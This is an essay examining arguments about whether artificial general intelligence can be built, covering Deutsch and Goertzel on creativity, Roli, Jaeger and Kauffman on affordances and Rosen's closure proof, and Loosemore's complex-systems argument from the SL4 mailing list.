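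Six decades without an AGI would be good evidence of a philosophical mistake only if nothing else explained the failure. Goertzel thought practical obstacles explained it, starting with computers much weaker than a brain. This seems right, since even a correct theory of flight would not have got anyone into the air with an engine that was too heavy. But his explanation doesn't show that Deutsch was wrong about the philosophy, because a field can lack both good hardware and good ideas.

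Goertzel compared building a mind with painting. A painter can make a beautiful picture without a theory of beauty, so an engineer might make a creative machine without a theory of creativity. This comparison challenges Deutsch's inference that somebody must explain creativity before anyone can build it, but not his premise that nobody can specify it.

A painter, though, can look at a half-finished picture and see whether the last hour's work improved it. Deutsch doubts that anyone can do this with a half-finished mind. He considers a scheme in which a program practises on human judges over the internet until it becomes an AGI. The scheme assumes that the longer a program keeps a judge unsure, the closer it is to being a person, and Deutsch sees no reason to expect that. So the comparison with painting works only if builders can recognise partial success, and Goertzel and Deutsch disagree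 about whether they can.

Goertzel also denied that explanation and prediction are opposed. Deutsch's essay points out that he had seen thousands of dates that began with "19", but wasn't surprised when dates began with "20" instead. A program that merely extended the pattern would have been wrong. But a program that had also seen people count and car odometers roll over could have predicted the change. The simplest way to predict all these things together is to represent how counting works. A system that has to predict enough different things may therefore need something very like an explanation.

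Deutsch could accept this and still say that prediction isn't enough. Ancient astronomers predicted the positions of the planets quite well by adding circles to circles in a model that wrongly put the Earth at the centre. Deutsch also thinks the standard way of learning from evidence, Bayesian updating, leaves out the creative part. Suppose a person watching the fire-maker has two guesses, that the groove is decoration or that it holds kindling, and gives each a probability of 50%. If kindling would go into the groove nine times in ten if the groove is meant to hold it, and one time in ten if the groove is decoration, then seeing it go in raises the probability of the kindling guess to 90%. But if the groove's real purpose is neither of these, no amount of updating will add it to the guesses.

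One answer is to start with every computable hypothesis, so that none ever has to be added. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that does this. It considers every program that could have generated the data and gives a program n bits long a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. But no computer can carry out the full calculation. Any real approximation has to pick a few promising candidates from an immense number, and picking them well is a large part of what people mean by creativity. Goertzel is right that explanation and prediction are not opposed, but that doesn't explain how to find good explanations.

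### The one case where it happened

Goertzel could have supported his point about theories with an example from Deutsch's own work, which is that evolution produced human creativity without any theory.

Deutsch's account of how this happened strengthens the example. He says people hardly innovated for hundreds of thousands of years, so the ability to innovate can't have given anybody much of an advantage. He thinks creativity evolved because it let people learn their elders' complicated knowledge, as when a child works out how to make fire. If so, natural selection favored faithful copying rather than new ideas, yet it produced minds that could later discover quantum theory.

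In his 2012 essay, Deutsch rejected artificial evolution as a way to build an AGI, arguing that a program would have to judge the candidates, and only a program that could already think could judge whether another one was thinking. Natural selection had no such judge, since our ancestors only had to survive and have children. In 2019 he considered evolving an AGI from a population of ape-like programs in a virtual world. He objected mainly that the experiment would cause vast suffering and that nobody knows how to prevent the resulting minds from building a society that suppresses new ideas. These are serious reasons not to try it, but they don't show that it would fail.

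Evolution produced human creativity without a theory of it, so a theory does not have to come first on every possible route. But evolution took a very long time and an enormous number of organisms, and engineers may not be able to do anything similar. They could still need a theory first for the routes that are practical.

### What "creative" usually means

Psychologists do have a standard definition of creativity, under which something is creative if it is both new and valuable. A random string of a thousand letters is almost certainly new but worthless, so it doesn't count, and neither does a bus timetable, which is valuable but not original. The definition leaves open who the thing must be new to. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody in history had before. A schoolgirl who works out for herself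 why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has been creative in the first sense.

Boden also distinguished three ways of arriving at new ideas. One, combinational creativity, joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. People had wheels for thousands of years, and suitcases for a long time, before wheeled suitcases became common. A program can easily list all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 everyday objects, but noticing that "suitcase and wheels" deserves more attention than "suitcase and soup" is hard.

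Exploratory creativity means finding something new within the rules of an existing style. In the twelve-tone method, which the composer Arnold Schoenberg devised to avoid the traditional keys, a piece is based on a row that contains each of the twelve notes once. There are 479,001,600 possible orders. For his Violin Concerto, Alban Berg chose one that starts G, B flat, D, F sharp, A, C, E, G sharp, B. The first three notes form a G minor chord, the third to fifth form D major, the fifth to seventh form A minor, and the seventh to ninth form E major. Berg followed every rule of the method and still found a row that contains chords from traditional harmony.

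Transformational creativity changes the rules so that previously impossible ideas become possible. Sixteenth-century mathematicians had a formula for equations such as x³ = 15x + 4, but for this one it required the square root of −121. No ordinary number has a negative square, so by the rules of the time the formula was useless here. Rafael Bombelli calculated with √−1 anyway, as if it were a number. The formula then gives x as the sum of the cube roots of 2 + 11√−1 and 2 − 11√−1, which are 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1. These add up to 4, which is a solution because 64 = 60 + 4.

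A program that always follows its rules can still transform some of them, because a programmer can store the rules of arithmetic as data and let the program alter them. A critic will answer that the program is only exploring a larger space, the space of possible rules. The same might be true of Bombelli, who broke one rule of algebra but kept most of the others. Whether a step counts as exploration or transformation depends partly on which rules people choose to list.

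None of this answers Deutsch's argument, which is about the process that produces creative ideas. Creativity is reasonably well defined as a property of results, but nobody has explained the process. The definition "new and valuable" lets people judge a finished idea but doesn't explain how anyone has such ideas, just as "a machine heavier than air that can fly" is a good definition of an aeroplane but is no help in building one.

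### Whether a vague idea can rule anything out

Even if creativity can't be defined, that doesn't show that machines can never be creative, though some people go further than Deutsch and say it does. For about two thousand years mathematicians failed to divide an arbitrary angle into three equal parts with a ruler and compass. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no general method exists, and he could do so only because algebra had by then made it possible to say exactly which lengths those tools can construct. To prove that no program can be creative, someone would likewise need to say exactly what programs can't do.

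We can sometimes tell that a thing lacks a property without fully defining the property. Biologists disagree about how to define life, but they can all tell that a brick isn't alive, because it lacks things that any living creature needs. Somebody could similarly argue that creativity requires a particular ability that no program can have. Penrose's argument about mathematical insight is of this type. But such an argument depends on the claim about that ability, not on creativity being poorly defined.

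Vagueness can even make the objection impossible to refute. If people stop calling a task "creative" whenever a machine learns to do it, machines will never count as creative, whatever they achieve. Deutsch complains about the opposite habit of dismissing human intelligence as a name for whatever nobody can program yet, which he regards as an excuse for the field's lack of progress.

### Whether anyone could recognise success

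A more modest claim is that, without a definition, nobody could tell whether a machine had succeeded. Deutsch thinks formal tests would be useless, because an AGI must be able to disobey and could show this by refusing to take the test. But he shares Turing's expectation that people will know an AGI when they see one. He argues that this ability won't help anybody build it.

In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch to imagine that a future language model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity, the theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum physics. In Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if…*, Altman adds that the model could tell the story of how it did it and why it chose the problem. He asked whether that would be an AGI. "I think it would, yes," Deutsch replied, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is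 The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

Deutsch cares about the story as much as the physics. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that people recognize one another as general intelligences by their stories, and that human thinking is mainly choosing motivations. A model that solved the problem because somebody typed it in might therefore not satisfy him.

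Deutsch's answer to Altman seems to conflict with his remark that the first sign of AGI would be a theory. The two are compatible if the theory would be the first sign that an AGI was coming, and the work on quantum gravity would be evidence that one had arrived. But GPT-8 would be a product of training, presumably without any theory of creativity behind it. By agreeing that it could qualify, Deutsch in effect named a result that would prove him wrong about how to build AGI.

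People already disagree about whether existing systems are AGI. Early in 2026 a commentary in Nature declared that language models are, because they perform well across enough fields. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objected that engineers build these systems to produce the signs of intelligence that such a judgement relies on, so using the same tests to build and evaluate them is circular.

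The objection is strong against tests of how human a piece of writing sounds, but much weaker against tests that don't depend on a reader's impression, such as whether a proof is valid or a drug cures a disease. An AGI would have to pass many tests of the second kind, and nobody needs a definition of creativity to run them. Windows Central objected to Altman's test because a model might solve quantum gravity and still be poor at other things, but people could check that by giving it other tasks.

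## The argument that only living things find new uses for things

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), a computer scientist and two biologists, argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that creativity requires the ability to find new uses for things, and that no program can have this ability. They conclude that nobody can build an AGI that runs on algorithms.

Their argument starts from the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance, a use that an object offers to a particular agent in a particular situation. A chair affords sitting to an adult but not to a horse. They also count obstacles, such as a locked door, as affordances.

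People use screwdrivers to tighten screws, but also to open tins of paint, wedge doors and scrape off putty. Roli and colleagues claim that nobody can list every use in advance, though they don't claim the uses are infinite in number. The uses depend on what people want and what else is around, and both keep changing, so no one in 1900 could have listed "prising open a mobile phone".

They also argue that nobody can deduce one use from another. An engine block powers a car, but it can also serve as a tractor's chassis or a paperweight. Its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and a person can crack coconuts on its corners. Someone who uses it as a paperweight cares only that it is heavy, so she learns nothing about its corners from that use.

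### From engine blocks to algorithms

Their argument against AGI goes roughly like this:

1. An algorithm works with a set of objects, properties and operations that somebody supplied, directly or indirectly.
2. All it can do with them is deduce consequences.
3. Nobody can list the uses of an object in advance or deduce them from one another.
4. So an algorithm can find only those uses that were already implicit in what somebody supplied.
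5. Organisms find other uses too.
6. So no algorithm can do everything an organism does, and an AGI would have to.

Their example is a planning program, which searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. It can work out that an engine block will open a coconut only if its programmers have told it that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting a breakable thing on such a corner breaks it, and that coconuts are breakable. They also compare a program's world to a box of LEGO bricks. The bricks fit together in a huge number of ways, but only through their connectors. Someone with sticky tape and a knife can ignore the connectors, and then nobody can say in advance what the parts are.

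They argue that organisms can find new uses for things because organisms maintain themselves. A living cell makes the enzymes that run its chemistry, and the chemistry supplies the material for new enzymes. If this cycle stops, the cell dies, so some things are good or bad for it even if it is aware of nothing. That gives it goals, which make some features of its surroundings matter to it. In their view, a program has no goals of its own because it has nothing at stake. They say that crows and chimpanzees can improvise, and that even bacteria can do so a little.

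### Whether programs only deduce

The second step confuses how a computer runs a program with how the program reaches conclusions. A computer's next state follows from its program, its present state and its input, but the program can still reach conclusions that don't follow from its evidence. A spam filter, for example, carries out its instructions exactly and still sometimes puts a wedding invitation in the junk folder, because it is guessing. A program could similarly guess that a heavy lump of iron might break a coconut, and then try it.

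A program also doesn't need to be told that engine blocks have sharp corners. Suppose it has only the shape of the block, the strength of the materials and the laws of mechanics. It can calculate that a force of 500 newtons, spread over 25 square centimetres of a flat face, presses on the coconut with 0.2 megapascals. At a corner, where the contact area might be one square centimetre, the same force gives 5 megapascals. From this, without being told anything about cracking, the program can discover that corners are good for cracking things.

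Roli and colleagues would presumably answer that this use was implicit in the mechanics. They argue similarly that although a deep learning network finds patterns nobody specified, its categories are still implicit in the algorithm and the training, and its designers chose what counts as doing well. They also accept that programs can surprise people, but say the behaviour is still deducible. However, if "implicit" covers everything that follows from the laws of mechanics, it also covers the coconut trick when a person discovers it. Turing had already pointed out that nobody automatically knows everything that follows from the facts they know.

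The third step also needs care, because a program can, in one sense, list the uses. A fixed program a few lines long can print every string of letters and spaces, shortest first, without ever finishing. Every use that anyone describes in those characters will eventually appear. "Crack coconuts on it" is one of about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, so the hard part, as with Solomonoff's ideal predictor, is picking out the good candidates.

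Language models can do some of this picking. A chatbot asked about an old engine block will readily suggest mooring a small boat to it. The suggestion may well appear in its training text, so this isn't evidence that the model invented anything, but it does show that the model can suggest uses without a programmer having to list them.

### How organisms decide what is relevant

Two years later Jaeger centred the argument on picking out what is relevant. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the small world of an algorithm, where somebody has fixed the possibilities, with the large world of an organism, where almost anything might matter. In noughts and crosses, only the nine squares matter. If a hiker's bootlace snaps, she might replace it with something from her rucksack or a hedge, or with the drawstring of her hood. If she were lost, other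 things would be relevant, for entirely different reasons.

They argue that choosing what is relevant can't itself be a computation. To solve a problem by computing, a system needs a goal, a set of possible actions and a range of solutions to search. Something has to select these from everything in the large world. If another computation selects them, it needs its own range of solutions to search, and so on forever. Rules of thumb such as "look for something long and thin" don't help, they say, because the hiker first has to recognise that the rule applies to her situation.

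But the regress ends once a system has a starting point that it did not choose. In Jaeger and colleagues' own account, a bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison without working out that sugar is relevant, because its ancestors' trial and error left it with the habit. If an inherited habit can give a bacterium its starting point, training could give a program one.

They would reply that the bacterium's habit keeps it alive, whereas a program's habits serve a goal that somebody else imposed. This is a real difference in whose goal is being served, but it doesn't show that the program will be worse at finding what matters for that goal. They also accept that algorithms can mimic or approximate how organisms judge relevance. They claim only that something will always be left over, and an engineer would want to know how much.

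### Whether a body would help

A robot acts in the physical world rather than one its programmers made up. Roli and colleagues consider a robot whose goal is to open coconuts and whose only tool is an engine block. By moving at random, it might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But they ask how it could know that this matters and that "the block moved to the left" does not. The solution might take several steps, and they argue that the robot could not tell whether it was getting closer. It would therefore need "blind luck" to succeed unless somebody had programmed the answer into it.

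This would be a fair description of a robot that could only move at random, but one that had learned to predict the effects of its actions could do better. If it had noticed that hard edges dent softer things, it could predict that a corner would damage the coconut, and a small crack would then be a sign of progress. Robotics researchers have worked on this kind of learning for years. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023), a survey, says that agents must learn affordances for themselves, and that a comprehensive model of affordances is a model of how the world behaves. It also lists picking out meaningful objects from raw sensor data as a challenge, which is close to the problem of relevance. The two critiques therefore describe a hard problem for robots, but engineers can make progress on it.

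Fixed sensors also don't limit a robot to things its makers thought of. A camera always produces a grid of coloured dots, but the dots can show an object that nobody had imagined when the camera was made. Human eyes also have a fixed set of receptors.

Roli and colleagues go further and say that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so that nothing it does comes from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* answered that language models have plenty of such history in the numbers they learned during training and in the text of the current conversation. He thought the phrase was an obscure way of saying "memory". He is right that the claim is false if taken literally, since two copies of a model trained differently will answer the same question differently. But Roli and colleagues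 also mean that an organism's history includes making its own parts, which a language model's does not.

### Whether finding a use requires wanting something

The argument depends heavily on goals. A locksmith who uses a strip of plastic from a drinks bottle to let a stranger into their flat has found a new use for the bottle, even though the stranger is the one who wanted the door open. It would be odd to say that the discovery counts only because the locksmith also wants to stay alive.

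Part of the dispute is over what "affordance" means. *Building Affordance Relations for Robotic Agents* (2021) reports that Gibson's idea has led to a vast range of definitions. According to *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022), Gibson himself thought an object's affordances were there regardless of what the perceiver needed at the moment. *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality* (2025) treats finding affordances as a computation in which an agent infers the possible actions and chooses the one with the best predicted result. Roli and colleagues tie affordances to a kind of goal that only self-maintaining things have. Their definition implies almost directly that programs have no affordances, but it doesn't imply that a program can't think of cracking a coconut on an engine block.

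Their definition of AGI includes setting one's own goals, but a machine could lack that ability and still do most of the intellectual tasks people do. They allow that algorithms might produce powerful AI with "quite impressive and general abilities", which many people would call AGI. Jaeger's follow-up, *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), is also about agency, and Jaeger says in the subtitle that artificial "agents" are not "(and won't be) proper agents".

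They don't rule out every machine. They suggest that people might build robots out of living cells, and worry that nobody could control a machine that chose its own goals.

### Rosen's proof

Both papers draw support from the mathematical biologist Robert Rosen, who claimed to have proved that no computer model can completely capture a living thing. He started from the question of what makes the things that do the making. A factory's machines make cars, but somebody else has to make and repair the machines, and somebody else again has to train the repairers. An organism has to do all of this itself. Rosen described how with three equations:

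B = f(A)
f = Φ(B)
Φ = B(f)

A is food, B is the network of chemicals in the cell, and f is the machinery, roughly the enzymes, that turns A into B. Φ is a repair process that makes new f out of B, and B acts on f to produce Φ. So everything that makes something in the system is itself made inside the system. Rosen called this "closure to efficient causation", after Aristotle's term for whatever produces a thing, as a sculptor produces a statue. The controversy is about whether a computer can model closure. Closure itself isn't controversial, as Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010) note in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, since an organism does have to make its own catalysts.

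Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, showed that the equations have a solution that a computer can handle. Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives

f = ((f(A))(f))(f(A)),

which defines f in terms of itself. This looks like a vicious circle, but programmers deal with such definitions all the time. In the lambda calculus, a notation that can express anything a Turing machine can compute, a function can take any function as its input, including itself. The notation contains an operator Y that, for any function M, produces something M leaves unchanged, so that YM = M(YM). Let G be the function that turns any x into ((x(A))(x))(x(A)). Then f = YG solves the equation, and B and Φ follow from it. In practice, one program would write a second, which would write a third, which would write the first again.

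Mossio and colleagues agree with Rosen that a computer running these programs would not produce its own hardware, so it would only simulate closure. They add that a full model of life might still be uncomputable for other reasons, such as chaotic chemistry in the cell. But a machine doesn't have to build itself to match what people can do.

The computer scientists Chu and Ho had already attacked the proof itself in 2006, in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life*. Rosen used a version of his system in which f makes both B and Φ. He assumed that in a machine, a separate part does each job. If the organism were a machine, f would therefore split into two parts, each needing its own maker. Φ would then have to split as well, and one of its parts would have no maker. Because closure requires everything in the system to have a maker, Rosen concluded that the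 organism is not a machine.

Chu and Ho objected that ordinary machines don't meet the assumption either. They imagined a grid of simple cells with a computer running in one half and nothing in the other, and then the same grid with the halves swapped. The same cell can help do the computer's job in the first case but not in the second. So even in a computer, what a part does depends on the rest of the system, and the assumption can't be used to tell organisms from machines.

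Rosen's defender A. H. Louie declared this criticism "null and void", and Chu and Ho (2007) replied to him in *The Localization Hypothesis and Machines*. Louie and Kercel (2007), in *Topology and life redux*, defended Rosen by arguing that his descriptions of life are inherently ambiguous and that computation forbids ambiguity. They traced this ambiguity to impredicativity, defining something by reference to a collection that includes it. Mossio and colleagues answered that Rosen's equations are circular without being impredicative, and that some impredicative systems are computable. Chu and Ho (2007), in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, thought the question was still open, because nobody had produced either a convincing living system in a computer or a rigorous argument that there can't be one.

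Roli and colleagues say that the lambda calculus result doesn't conflict with Rosen. On their reading, he meant that any given model will miss some of an organism's behaviour, though someone can always extend the model to include it. They compare this with Gödel's theorem, and remark that the statements about numbers that the usual theory can neither prove nor disprove are "exceedingly rare in practice". If the comparison holds, the behaviour that a good program misses might be just as rare, and engineers could tolerate that.

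### What would count against them

Roli and colleagues raise what they call a "quite serious" objection to their own view, that experiments may not be able to distinguish real agency from a sophisticated imitation. They answer that their account explains more, because it covers self-repair as well as behaviour that looks purposeful. That may be a good reason for biologists to adopt it, but it does little to support the claim that no algorithm could do what organisms do.

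Watching organisms can't establish that claim. A scientist's record of a crow's tricks, however long, is a finite list of situations and responses, and a program could reproduce the whole list by storing it.

Evidence from machines could count against the argument. Engineers could freeze a robot's program, have strangers build objects unlike any it had encountered, and set it problems that it could solve only by finding a use for them. If, with no answers programmed in, it solved far more of them than a robot moving at random, the claim about the coconuts would be wrong. The argument also relies on the claim that simulations of evolution such as Tierra and Avida, in which small programs compete and copy themselves, all eventually stop producing anything new. A simulation that kept producing new things would remove that evidence.

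Either result could challenge their argument only if they said beforehand which uses are implicit in a given program. They say Avida's creatures could exploit "new" foods only because the programmers had made those things edible at the start. If they can say the same about any success after seeing it, no observation of a machine could count against their argument.

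## Loosemore's complex systems problem

Richard Loosemore thinks engineers can build an AGI, but not in the way they usually try. In September 2005, he posted *The Relevance of Complex Systems* to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI, arguing that AGI designers were ignoring what scientists had learned about complex systems. In a follow-up the next day, *Re: The Relevance of Complex Systems*, he asked whether he was saying that nobody could build an AGI at all, and answered "NO!" He published a fuller version of the argument as a workshop paper in 2007 and applied the idea to psychology in *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto* (2013).

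Loosemore's argument starts from what he calls the global-local disconnect, the lack of any analytic way to get from the rules for a system's parts to the behaviour of the whole. His example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of live and dead cells. At each step, a live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. One pattern of five live cells, the glider, reappears every four steps one square further along a diagonal, so it seems to move across the grid. Nothing in the rules describes movement, and people found the glider by running the game. Loosemore claims that no equations will ever let us derive a list of all the possible regular patterns from the rules.

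When Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher on the list, called this chaos theory, Loosemore answered that chaos theory has no relevance to AI. He wrote that connecting many simple units that adapt and exchange messages usually produces a system that behaves chaotically or quickly gets stuck in one state. He was interested in the few systems that instead show order, and he called only those "complex".

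### The argument

Loosemore's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Some systems behave in regular ways that nobody can derive from the rules their parts follow.
2. The parts of such systems usually affect one another in tangled, nonlinear ways.
3. Every serious design for an AGI has parts like this, at least once it covers how the system learns and develops.
4. So an AGI will probably have a global-local disconnect too.
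5. Designers usually choose the parts by thinking about the behaviour they want. They get a small version working, then extend and adjust it.
6. If there is a disconnect, this method can lead them into a family of designs that never reaches human-level intelligence, however long they keep adjusting.
7. So researchers should find out by experiment which parts produce which behaviour.

A program that reasons by logic shows what Loosemore has in mind in steps 5 and 6. People reason, so a designer gives the program a store of statements and some rules for deriving new ones. Each rule derives only true statements from true statements. But the rules also allow endless useless conclusions, such as deriving "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese" from "it is raining". How intelligent the program is depends mostly on which conclusions it draws, and the rules of logic don't determine that. Loosemore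 thinks that in a large system, behaviour stops following from the design in the part that makes these choices.

Loosemore offers no proof of step 4 and thinks nobody could give one, since the proof would have to derive the behaviour of a whole mind from its parts. He relies instead on experience with other systems. In 2008 he listed four properties that, in his view, make a system impossible to understand. The spread of rumours through a school has all four. Pupils remember what they heard last week (memory), become more sceptical after somebody fools them (development), trust some friends more than others (identity), and may ignore a story twice but repeat it the third time they hear it (nonlinearity). Loosemore wrote that nobody understands any natural or engineered system whose parts interact in all these ways.

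Readers of an AGI mailing list objected that programmers had built AI systems that had all four properties and worked more or less as intended. One critic gave Google's network of computers as an example. The critic said Loosemore then limited his claim to powerful AGIs, without saying how powerful a system has to be before design fails. So the four properties don't make design impossible. They may make it harder as systems grow, but nobody knows by how much.

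Loosemore also took encouragement from physicists who had found properties of a system that were "simply decoupled from the fundamental interactions" of its parts. But their results concern infinite systems. Brains and computers are finite, and Gu, one of the physicists, agreed that it was unclear what the results meant for finite systems.

### The quarrel on SL4

Yudkowsky wanted to build an AI that he could be sure would be friendly to people, so he had given up what he called "blind exploration". His standard for a good mind was Bayesian updating, combined with choosing the action with the best expected result. In a message that Loosemore quoted, Yudkowsky offered to bet that he could describe how AIXI would produce any three subtleties of real intelligence that Loosemore named. AIXI is a hypothetical agent with unlimited computing power that predicts with Solomonoff's ideal predictor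 and chooses the action with the best expected result.

Loosemore replied that the ancient astronomers who added circles to circles could have made the same offer. They could have matched any planet's path and still been wrong about why planets move. He thought Yudkowsky was confusing a formula that describes intelligent behaviour with the mechanism that produces it.

Yudkowsky answered, as Loosemore quotes him, that ellipses are better than circles upon circles because they are simpler. If the planets moved in ellipses but ellipses took too long to calculate, astronomers would have to use circles as an approximation, but they would still need to know that they were approximating an ellipse. In his view, practical programs approximate Bayesian reasoning in the same way that the circles approximate the ellipse.

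This answers the charge of confusion well, but it doesn't help anyone choose a machine's parts. Yudkowsky himself had compared his theory to knowing how to measure an aeroplane's lift, which is not the same as knowing how to build an aeroplane. He and Loosemore still disagreed about whether a machine with Bayesian parts would behave like a Bayesian reasoner as a whole. Loosemore thought a machine that did so would be "an utter freak of a complex system", because the complex systems people had studied behaved very differently from their parts.

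Some properties carry over from parts to wholes, even in a complex system. If every entry in a company's ledger has equal debits and credits, so does the entire ledger, even if nobody can predict what the company will do next. Michael Wilson (2005), in *RE: Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, claimed that designers could similarly combine rational components into a rational system. He admitted that this would be hard to do without making the system hopelessly slow, and he had no working example.

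Wilson also answered Loosemore's claim that if working AGIs are complex, nobody can guarantee that one will be friendly. He argued that a designer would not have to predict everything the system did, only that its goals would stay within certain bounds. Plenty of existing technology, he said, is complex in only some respects. For example, engineers can predict a car engine's power quite well even though nobody can predict each swirl of burning gas inside it.

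Wilson wrote that people might well also build an AGI through "emergence", given enough computing power, neuroscience or luck, but that it would very probably be hostile to human goals. So he and Loosemore agreed that an AGI was possible, and that somebody might build one without being able to derive its behaviour.

Yudkowsky also asked for one technical prediction from the study of complex systems that would help him guess what an AI would do. Another subscriber, Phil Goetz (2005), had already suggested two in *Re: Terms of debate for Complex Systems Issues*. The first was that a system's goals might follow a power law, so that, for example, each doubling of importance would cut the number of goals by the same factor. The second was that a system might change abruptly from static to dynamic, and then to unstable, as it spent more effort on new hypotheses and less on confirmed ones. Yudkowsky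 said that Goetz was "making stuff up at random", but that these were decent examples of the kind of prediction he wanted.

Loosemore refused to supply a prediction of this sort because his complaint was about a whole approach. He challenged Yudkowsky in turn to show him a working system that formed ever more abstract concepts, in subjects far from its original programming, without any mechanism likely to make it complex. Yudkowsky had no such system, nor did Loosemore have a working AGI of the complex kind. Wilson (2005) pointed out in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal* that nobody had built a complete AGI, so it made little sense to demand one as a standard for research.

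### Mechanisms that make no sense

In 2008 a blogger summarised the paper as being about tasks, such as planning, that are too complicated to predict. Loosemore replied in a long comment that his claim was about the mechanisms inside a mind, not the difficulty of its tasks. He added that the trouble these mechanisms caused would be easy to miss, because the design would stop improving, with no separate problem that a project could give to its best engineers.

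He gave a made-up example on a mailing list the same year. Suppose evolution had built minds out of units called concept builders, which constantly fight one another. Most are asleep at any moment, some produce offspring, and now and then one becomes obsessed with what a few others are doing. An observer would still see a lot of order. One unit would seem to stand for "chair" and another for "upside-down", and a new unit would look like a combination of two old concepts. An engineer would naturally build a tidier version, in which each unit had an exact meaning and new concepts formed by clear rules. But in Loosemore's story the mind worked because of the fighting, so the tidy version would be far less intelligent without it.

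He thought such a mind might be 99% understandable, with only 1% that seemed to serve no purpose. The *Manifesto* likewise calls human cognition "almost certainly a partial complex system". The other 1% might be a mechanism that tracks some quantity with no meaning in terms of thoughts or concepts. No one could deduce that the mechanism was needed, or explain afterwards why it helped. Loosemore's boldest prediction is that every workable mind may be like this, not just the human one.

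He presented this as a risk, not a certainty. John Rose replied to the example by suggesting that the brain's untidiness might partly reflect the messy natural world in which it evolved, and he wondered whether other forms of intelligence would share it. If not, an odd mechanism in the human brain would be a poor guide to what an AGI needs.

Loosemore also claimed that there would be no relationship between what a missing mechanism had to do and what it looked like, so an engineer might as well work through every possible mechanism. This seems too strong. Evolution had to reach the human brain by small changes, and each version had to work well enough for its owner to survive. Partial forms of these odd mechanisms must therefore have been useful, or at least harmless. Loosemore could reply that an engineer starts from a tidy design, and that there may be no path of small, workable changes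 from there to a working mind. That is possible, but he has not shown that it is likely.

### Building many minds and comparing them

His remedy is to experiment, an approach he called "theoretical psychology" in the 2007 paper. Researchers would guess at the mechanisms of intelligence, build many systems with different versions of them, and see how each whole system behaved. They would also stay as close as they could to what psychologists know about the human mind, because evolution has already produced a working design there.

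On SL4, Loosemore said he wanted software that would let someone who wasn't an expert programmer produce 100 designs for a mind, feed them all the same data, compare what went on inside them, and move on to another 100 the following week. Wilson replied that nobody can invent designs that quickly unless the designs are very simple, which would cover the possibilities too coarsely, or very similar, which would cover them too slowly. Ready-made modules would speed things up, but most of the hard work would then go into choosing and building them.

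The arithmetic supports Wilson. If a design involves 20 choices with ten options each, there are 10²⁰ possible designs, and testing them all at 100 a week would take about 19 million billion years. Loosemore didn't intend to test them all, but to find a good design without doing so, he needs similar designs to behave similarly, so that each result helps him choose what to test next. His own method therefore becomes less effective as the relationship between parts and performance weakens. Starting with designs similar to the human mind would help, but only if psychologists already know enough about the mind to identify such designs.

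Wilson also doubted that the method was new. Douglas Lenat had tried hundreds of rules of thumb in his self-modifying program Eurisko, and researchers usually resort to trial and error when a system disappoints them. Loosemore answered that nobody had systematically varied the mechanisms of complete AGI systems. He also claimed in the paper that the few similar attempts had quickly produced impressive results, but a few successes are not enough to estimate how often the approach would fail.

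The *Manifesto* makes a related recommendation to psychologists. Loosemore argues that if researchers look for the best model of each mental ability separately, the models will never converge on a single theory of the mind. For example, the model that best fits experiments on reading might assume that people store words whole, while the best model of spelling might assume that they store strings of letters. A slightly worse model of reading and a slightly worse model of spelling might share one kind of memory, but researchers who kept only the best model of each ability would never find that pair.

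So Loosemore proposes that psychologists build "generators", each producing a large set of models when researchers vary its settings. A framework, a rough draft of a theory of the whole mind, would organise the generators, and researchers would look for models that fit together within it. His own framework is a generalised version of connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units. He says the method would need a new kind of software tool.

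### Whether builders can live with the complexity

A reader of the 2008 blog post thought that Loosemore's point was not new, because the halting problem had already ruled out a general method for predicting what programs do. Programmers occasionally prove a subroutine correct, but almost never a whole program, and they still write software that works. The reader saw no reason for AI programs to be different.

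This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that builders need a proof in advance, but Loosemore is worried about what happens when a system fails. If an accounts program prints the wrong total, the programmer can usually trace the mistake to a particular line and fix it. If an artificial mind stopped improving, its builders might find no such line, because the mind could be missing something nobody had thought of.

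The blogger had a different objection, that some unpredictability comes from the problem and not from the mechanism. A van can make 20 deliveries in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders. A programmer who writes a search for the shortest route can't predict the answer, but she understands how the program works. The blogger conceded to Loosemore that on harder problems a program has to take shortcuts, that good shortcuts seldom follow from the statement of the problem, and that people may have to find them by experiment.

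Loosemore was right that this misses his argument, because he never inferred complex minds from hard tasks. But his correction also weakens his case, because if a fully understood program can produce answers nobody predicted, surprising behaviour in an AI is not by itself evidence of a global-local disconnect.

Ben Goertzel accepted the complexity but kept building his AGI system, Novamente. Goertzel (2007) wrote that the project focused unusually closely on how things like a self could emerge from lower-level learning. In an email discussion that also involved James Ratcliff, he agreed with Loosemore that AGI systems contain a lot of complexity and that people could probably not tune all of a system's settings from outside. But he thought an AGI could tune itself if slightly simpler components adjusted the more complex ones. He conceded that he had no proof, but said Loosemore was relying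 on intuition too.

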